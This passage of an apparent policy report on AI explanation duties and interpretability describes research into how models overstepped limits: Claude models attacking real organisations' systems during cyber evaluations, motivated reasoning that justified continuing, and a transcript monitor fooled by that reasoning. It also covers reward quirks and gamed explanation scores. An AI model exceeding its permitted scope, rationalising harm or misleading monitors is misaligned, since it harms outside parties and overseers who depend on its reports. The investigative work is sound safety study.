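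GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data, but for GPT-5.5 it could only add an instruction to Codex to suppress them. A credit vendor could easily face the same problem. If it discovered that a reward had made its model too harsh on self-employed applicants, the next version might already have learned the same behavior.

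The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is strong but incomplete. In nearly a quarter of the datasets, the reward did not favour creature words. OpenAI also doesn't report training a second model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared, which would have been the most direct test. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, but that removed the prompt and did not change the trained weights. The drop therefore confirms that the personality mattered but doesn't show how much the reward contributed to the mentions.

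The investigation also can't explain any particular mention of a goblin. After the 175% rise, there were 275 mentions for every 100 at the old rate. Even if the reward caused the entire increase, about 36% of the mentions would have appeared anyway, and OpenAI's figures don't show which ones.

Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to investigate, since anyone can search for the word. If a model became slightly too cautious about debt, it would keep using the same words, and the vendor would have to compare its recommendations on similar applicants to notice the change.

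### Anthropic's first explanation, and its second

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to find information hidden on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

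Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, a week after the review began. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and an alignment failure means the model itself did not behave as its developers intended. Anthropic based this view largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they usually described the real systems as part of the exercise.

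Some facts in the July account already suggested otherwise. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Anthropic also criticised how far Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, had gone to complete its task.

On 9 September Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the earlier conclusion. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what the model had said. It now identified two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness in pursuing a task. The misconfiguration remained part of the explanation, because the incidents would not have happened on a properly isolated network.

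The first search had also missed some of the relevant records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found this incident while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious.

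### Why did Anthropic change its mind?

The September assessment compared what Mythos 5 wrote during the incident with how the same model responded under other conditions. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run separately, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described the evidence that way in only three cases, about 1%. The model could recognise the evidence, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain the mistake.

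Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to its harmful plan, up to about 88% of the answers acknowledged that its actions might do so. This share fell almost to zero later in the run, although the evidence had not weakened. When Anthropic described the answer as a private note that no operator would read, the share that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

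The most useful tests were replays with edited evidence:

| Model | What Anthropic added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | At one point, the model noted that its target might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but its actions hardly changed |
| Mythos 5 | An unambiguous statement that it had reached the real internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
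| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before its next action | It stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It still acted against the company in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted in about 23% of runs, mostly only reading data |
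| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | It never acted |

These results suggest different explanations for the two models. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but assumed it had permission, so evidence about permission changed its behaviour. Evidence that the internet was real mostly changed what Mythos 5 wrote rather than what it did. Someone who read only the damage reports might have assumed the incidents had the same cause.

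The replays also undermined a reason for cautious optimism that Anthropic had given in the July account. The third model involved, an internal research model, had stopped by itself after recognising a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment for up to ten actions, it backed down in only 5.5% of runs. If every further ten actions brought the same independent chance of stopping, half of the runs would have stopped after about 120 actions. But if the model tended to make the same choice each time, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely. In either case, the original transcript had recorded an unusual outcome, which nobody could have discovered by reading the transcript alone.

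Measurements inside the network added little. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of those, automatically generated descriptions of its activations suggested that the environment was real. Other descriptions suggested that the model was building a justification for continuing, but Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing at those moments, so the descriptions may only have summarised the text. Anthropic treats these findings as inconclusive on their own, which seems right because such descriptions often contain invented details.

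### Did training cause it?

Anthropic found no single cause in its training records. Milder forms of biased reasoning occurred during training but did not become more common as it went on, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged them consistently.

Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably contributed. It had trained two versions, and only one included exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises more usable, and its test results were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released that one. The company now considers this a mistake.

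A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of the model and continued its training with a wider range of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower means less biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, while the released model averaged about 4.1. The exercises reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and the experiment doesn't show where it came from. OpenAI's account of the goblins includes no comparable training experiment.

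Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, including what it means for a model to hold a belief. They used language models to classify most of the outputs and could not check every classification by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

The case also shows how a model's stated reasons can mislead an automated investigation. Anthropic tested whether a monitoring system that uses another Claude model to review transcripts would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the system flagged about 50%. A bank that used a language model to review refusals might get a similar result if the reviewer also saw the first model's confident explanation.

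### The UK institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a similar incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. Here the internet access was deliberate. AISI's first explanation was that the model had persisted at a very hard task. In some runs a faulty prompt had also made the task seem impossible within the permitted scope, and nobody had told the model not to target outsiders. AISI added that it could not yet be certain when the model understood that its actions were real, and Anthropic's July account should have included a similar caveat.

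Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which introduced a longer study of the most serious run, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When the history of an AI task becomes too long, the software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took one such summary from just before a harmful step and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

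With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope, but with all 16, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise how worrying those three runs are, but the large drop also helps explain the behaviour, because it shows that a direct prohibition had much more effect than adding facts about the victim. Anthropic's reminder about permitted targets had a similar effect.

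The summary may have contributed to the original attack by describing real people as "personas", which suggested that they were part of the exercise. The researchers replaced such wording with neutral language in all their replays, and the model continued anyway, so the misleading wording wasn't necessary for the attack, though the replays don't show how much it contributed. For the loan system, this is a good reason to keep every intermediate summary, since a later step may rely on the summary instead of the applicant's documents.

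Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". They found 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas ordinary errors should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. In one case, a model took a file for an AI coding assistant as proof that the project's maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

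This is a reasonable inference, but the evidence for a motive is indirect. AISI lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model and relied heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers. The result also depended on the question. Six of seven models often attacked despite saying that an attack would cause harm, but the contradiction was clear in only three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

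The researchers created 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step against an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 1%. The behaviour is evidently a wider tendency. The differences between models are harder to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the newer Claude models often suspected an alignment test, which may be why they behaved better.

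### What would this mean for one refused loan?

The investigations differed greatly in how long they took and how much outsiders could check:

| Case | Main records | Discovery to published explanation | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, July 2025 | Software changes and instructions | 4 days | Public replies and some of the prompts |
| Goblins | Usage counts, training answers, reward scores, fine-tuning data | About 5 months | How often the models mentioned goblins |
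| Anthropic's incidents | Full transcripts, activations, training records | About 7 weeks for the second explanation | One published transcript; METR agreed to review the rest |
| AISI's incident | Full transcripts and written reasoning | About 12 weeks | The method and edited excerpts; METR received access to the transcripts |

Configuration changes were the quickest to trace because someone had made them at a known time and could undo them. A credit vendor using another company's model could also investigate such a change, as long as it kept the old prompt and could still run the same model version. It could not repeat OpenAI's comparison of reward scores or Anthropic's training experiment, because the model maker holds the records needed for both.

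The slower investigations are also hard to finish within the AI Act's usual 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic published its first explanation well within that time but had to withdraw its main conclusion. A vendor's first report should therefore state which causes it has tested and which it has inferred from the model's own words.

Anthropic came closest to explaining a single event, after weeks of work on one transcript, but its strongest findings are about how often the model would do something. In one set of reruns from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the model took actions outside its test environment only about 45% of the time. The bias made the attack more likely, but chance also helped determine whether it happened that time.

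Such a finding can still help a refused applicant. For example, the vendor might discover that a prompt change raised the refusal rate for self-employed applicants from 30% to 40% for two weeks. On average, one in four of those refusals would not have happened under the old prompt. The vendor may be unable to identify which ones, but the bank can reassess every self-employed applicant it refused during those two weeks.

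## Do explanation duties help or distort interpretability research?

Explanation duties give interpretability researchers potential customers and a practical reason to check their results. They also reward methods that always produce a presentable answer, whether or not it is true. There is little evidence yet of how strong either effect is, partly because a vendor can usually comply without describing what happened inside its model.

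### Does the law require internal causes?

The AI Act doesn't prescribe an explanation technique. *Unlocking the Black Box*, a legal analysis of the Act, notes that the exact techniques and requirements still have to be worked out and tested in practice. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that EU and US rules specify the result and leave the method to the company.

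Many legal writers think this is how it should be. Sovrano and colleagues treat an explanation as an answer that helps its audience understand something, and add that legal explanations may go beyond causal accounts. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that the law already requires government agencies, companies and trustees to give reasons so that others can oversee their decisions, and suggests that similar institutions could constrain AI systems that nobody fully understands. For systems that work in several steps, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance will depend on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes.

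The explanation the refused applicant needs depends on what they want to do. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes three purposes of an explanation: justifying the use of the model, showing someone how to get a better result next time, and letting them contest a past decision. A circuit diagram would not help the applicant try again or contest the refusal. To try again, they need to know how far their debts must fall, and to contest the refusal, they need to know that the system used an income of €2,900 instead of €3,200.

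*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, built by a different system with different logic. This is a good argument against relying on attributions alone, but it doesn't apply to rerunning the original model with one fact changed, because that result comes from the model itself.

In *A Procedural Sedative*, the legal researcher Metikoš (2025) argues that EU data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. Companies choose what to disclose and have an interest in calming people down, and independent checks are almost impossible because technical information is excluded. Metikoš also expects companies to use the trade-secret procedure to delay, since the authorities that must review the material are already overloaded.

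The claim about accuracy seems too strong, because the Court of Justice of the European Union required an account of the procedure "actually applied". But Metikoš is right that the applicant has no reliable way to tell when an explanation is false.

The duties require true statements about causes, but mostly about causes in the input, such as debts or a missed payment. A vendor can test those by changing the applicant's file and checking whether the output changes. It needs evidence from inside the model mainly for causes that aren't in the file, such as the applicant's sex when the model has inferred it.

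### Do the duties bring in money?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called the opacity of AI models a "legal blocker" in mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions. He wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries that value explanations, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest in it too.

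This shows that at least one large AI company expected a market. But a lender can meet the demand with a scoring model that people can read, and then it has no reason to pay for research on neural networks.

Demand that depends on a regulator's guidance can also disappear when the guidance is withdrawn. Lan and colleagues consider a 2023 circular from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau the most technically specific requirement of its kind. It required a lender that refused credit because of someone's spending to identify which behaviour was responsible. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Bureau withdrew its circulars on explaining credit decisions on 12 May 2025, although the underlying duty to give specific reasons remains. Colorado, by contrast, will require explanations of consequential automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

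Interpretability research receives public funding, but it is unclear whether legal duties to explain decisions led to any of it. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge support from the US National Science Foundation and from a programme on safe and explainable AI at ARPA-H, a US health-research agency. They also received grants from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, including one for technical AI safety research. Many researchers care about interpretability mainly because it might reveal dangerous behaviour in powerful models, and they would presumably seek funding for it even without a legal duty to explain decisions.

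### Do they preserve what researchers need?

To study how a behaviour developed, researchers need checkpoints from different stages of training, the training data, and logs of the cases in question. The AI Act only partly helps, because its rules on keeping documentation and logs don't clearly require a vendor to keep old weights, and researchers can't run experiments on a model using only its documentation.

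OpenAI could trace the source of its models' references to goblins because it still had the training answers and reward scores. A vendor could satisfy the documentation rules without keeping either in a form that would allow such an investigation. The documentation also goes to authorities, which must protect confidential information, so it doesn't automatically reach universities.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest that technical standards should require vendors to supply a test environment in which third parties can repeat the vendor's tests with little effort, and to record any differences from the original environment. An outside laboratory could then run the tests itself. This is still only a proposal, and a vendor could give access only to its official assessors.

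### Would a second analyst agree?

Mahale's GPT-2 study is the best evidence that legal duties can improve interpretability research. Researchers already knew that several circuits can fit the same behaviour. Mahale started from the premise that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion, and asked what a company would file under the AI Act. Equally defensible analyses led to different statements in 73.2% of pairs. The study gave researchers a way to measure the disagreement and regulators a possible threshold.

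Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small neural networks perform a type of mathematical operation. A third paper later found that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared directly because they relied on different methods. A company that had relied on either of the first two papers would not have learned from peer review that the account was only partly right.

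One proposal is a public platform where researchers could post failed replications, criticisms and small additional experiments at any time. Researchers would debate guidelines there and revise them as evidence accumulated. Software would also track which assumptions each claim depends on and warn everyone following the claim if one of them turned out to be false.

Lan and colleagues use an invented medical example to show how such an audit might work. A study reports finding the parts of a model that recognise urgent heart symptoms. The auditors repeat the experiment and get similar results, but notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose restoring one part of the model raises that probability from 10% to 20%, while the probability of "non-urgent" rises from 15% to 40%. By the study's measure, this would count as support for "urgent", although the lead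 of "non-urgent" has grown from 5 to 20 percentage points. In their example, when the auditors compare the two answers, several supposedly important parts have little effect or the opposite effect, so the auditors reject the study's main claim.

Fields such as genetics and medicine have comparable reporting rules, but Lan and colleagues have not yet tested their platform and acknowledge that it would need many active users. They also built a simple program that uses a language model to check a written explanation against ten guidelines. A sample explanation met eight but failed the two on repeating the analysis from different starting points and considering equally good circuits. The program checks the text without rerunning the experiments, so a company might pass by adding the right sentences. Lan and colleagues warn that a completed checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

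*Position* (2026), which audited ten interpretability papers, makes the more modest demand that researchers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. A regulator could adopt this rule soon, because it doesn't require agreement on the best method.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

If a regulator sets a minimum score for explanations, vendors will have a reason to raise the score by any available means. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that this can be easy in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

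They studied explanations that highlight the most important words in a text. One common score, comprehensiveness, measures how much the model's confidence falls when someone deletes the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

Suppose a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident after the highlighted words are deleted. The score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A related score, sufficiency, measures the model's confidence when it gets only the highlighted words.

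Texts with missing words look different from ordinary reviews, so Hsia and colleagues trained a second program to recognise them. This program left the model's output unchanged for ordinary reviews. When it detected that the highlighted words were missing, it set the confidence to zero, which raised the score in the example from 0.3 to the maximum of 0.7.

The model's predictions on ordinary reviews stayed the same, and so did the highlighted words, but the comprehensiveness scores rose sharply:

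| Highlighting method | Original score | Score with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlighting with the trick scored higher than any real method without it. Hsia and colleagues also got the best possible results on EVAL-X, a set of scores meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer. An explanation could do this by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

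These experiments used older language models and a deliberate trick, and nobody has shown that a credit vendor uses such a trick. The scores may still be useful to an engineer who has no reason to cheat. For a legal test, an assessor should use complete, realistic loan files with one fact changed, because those would be harder for the vendor's software to recognise than texts with parts missing.

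A vendor could also, without cheating, get a better result by choosing a convenient measure. In Mahale's study, the rule for choosing a circuit's size found an acceptable circuit in 3,947 of 3,960 analyses that used comprehensiveness, but in only 877 of 3,960 that used sufficiency. A vendor that needs a result for its documentation would have a reason to prefer comprehensiveness.

Sovrano and colleagues' ranking of explanation methods against the AI Act could have a similar effect. In their "compliance scores", a method gets no credit for a required property that its documentation doesn't mention. This discourages developers from omitting required properties, but it may also reward them for writing about a property before anyone has tested it properly.

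Training a model to satisfy a checker could do more damage than choosing a convenient score, because it could teach the model to leave out its real reasons. Something similar happened with one of Google's models, which came to mention its shortcuts less often.

Accurate predictions don't validate an explanation either. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) expresses the problem this way:

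*p_q*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*)

Here *o* is everything anyone has recorded, *z* is the hidden reason, and *q* is a theory of how the two are related. Summing over all possible hidden reasons gives *p*(*o*) whichever theory one chooses, so the records alone can't show which theory is true. For example, if a borrower defaults as predicted, the forecast was right whether the model reacted to debts or to a postcode. An investigator could distinguish between the two theories by changing only the postcode and running the model again to get a new observation.

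### Is it too early to write methods into law?

Amodei's essay supports some legal duties but opposes making companies scan the inside of their models. He hopes for an "MRI for AI" that could reliably reveal problems such as a tendency to lie, and would bet on researchers achieving it within five to ten years. Until then, he argues, it isn't clear what a law should require. He would instead make companies publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which ones behave more responsibly.

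Amodei has an interest in light regulation, but later evidence supports his caution about mandatory scans. When Anthropic investigated its models' attacks on real systems in 2026, it treated measurements inside the network as inconclusive on their own. His argument concerns dangerous tendencies in powerful models, so it gives a bank no reason to withhold from an applicant the facts that led to a refusal.

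European standards could make an immature method hard to replace, because a vendor that follows an officially cited standard doesn't have to defend its own approach in detail. If the standard named one way of finding circuits, a vendor would have little legal incentive to use a better one.

A committee might also standardise the wrong thing. In Mahale's study, the choices of what to substitute for disabled parts and which altered sentences to use explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, yet fixing the substitution method did little to reduce disagreement. The choice of performance measure mattered most to what analysts would file, but it explained only 0.7% of the variation in size.

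Lan and colleagues propose draft standards that anyone can challenge and revise, in reply to the objection that it is too early for standards. They argue that general techniques, such as changing a model's activations and observing the result, will outlast particular tools. They don't want anyone to rely on an audit system before people have tested it in practice. This puts them close to Amodei's position that researchers should develop standards now but the law should not yet require a particular technique.

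Bisconti and Galisai's advice for European standards is also consistent with this. They argue that engineers don't yet accept explanations of a model's internals as proof of safety for many AI systems, so vendors should rely on repeated tests, statistics and a written argument that connects each claim to its evidence. They also recommend that general standards describe families of tests and let each sector set its own thresholds. A lending standard could then require a vendor to rerun disputed loan refusals without prescribing an interpretability method.

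### Partial tools or complete understanding?

Orgad and colleagues think researchers should judge interpretability by what it enables people to do, and should compare it with simpler methods. In one benchmark, ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often worked better than interpretability methods for steering a model's behaviour. They also cite a group of researchers who favour a "pragmatic" approach of solving specific problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model.

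Explanation duties suit this approach because they give researchers specific questions to answer, such as whether a model used an applicant's inferred sex. A reliable answer is useful to a regulator even without a complete account of the model.

However, Orgad and colleagues describe verification as largely unsolved, even for models with public weights. The difficulty is showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent. If a law required vendors to certify, by inspecting a model's internals, that it does not discriminate, it would therefore demand more than researchers can currently provide.

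Research without an immediate use still matters. The interpretability researcher David Bau argues that nobody can predict which techniques will eventually be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work is worthwhile. They cite a 2021 account of how certain layers store information, which recommended no specific application but later motivated methods for editing what a model has learned. If funding depended too closely on producing compliance documents, work like this might lose funding.

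### Who outside the company can check?

The AI Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also generally exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore train a small credit model and study its internal workings without preparing a vendor's technical documentation. A bank that used the same model on real applicants couldn't rely on the research exemption.

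These exemptions free researchers from duties but don't give them a right to access anyone else's model. Outside researchers therefore mainly study models with public weights, while many of the most powerful models are closed. Even the UK AI Security Institute lacked information about Mythos 5's training when it investigated that model's attacks.

The AI Act allows the AI Office to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Office can do this when it lacks the information to assess compliance or needs to investigate systemic risks. A researcher who suspects that a bank's credit model reacts to postcodes can't start such an evaluation.

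Metikoš would like courts to interpret Article 86 much more broadly, to require readable models in high-stakes decisions and as much access as possible for critical outsiders. This would address the problem of vendors checking their own explanations, but the article gives a right only to the affected person, so a court would have to stretch its wording a long way. Legislators could instead give accredited researchers access to a working copy of a high-risk model and a set of test files with the personal data removed. The researchers could then test the vendor's stated factors without publishing the model's weights or handling anyone's bank statements.
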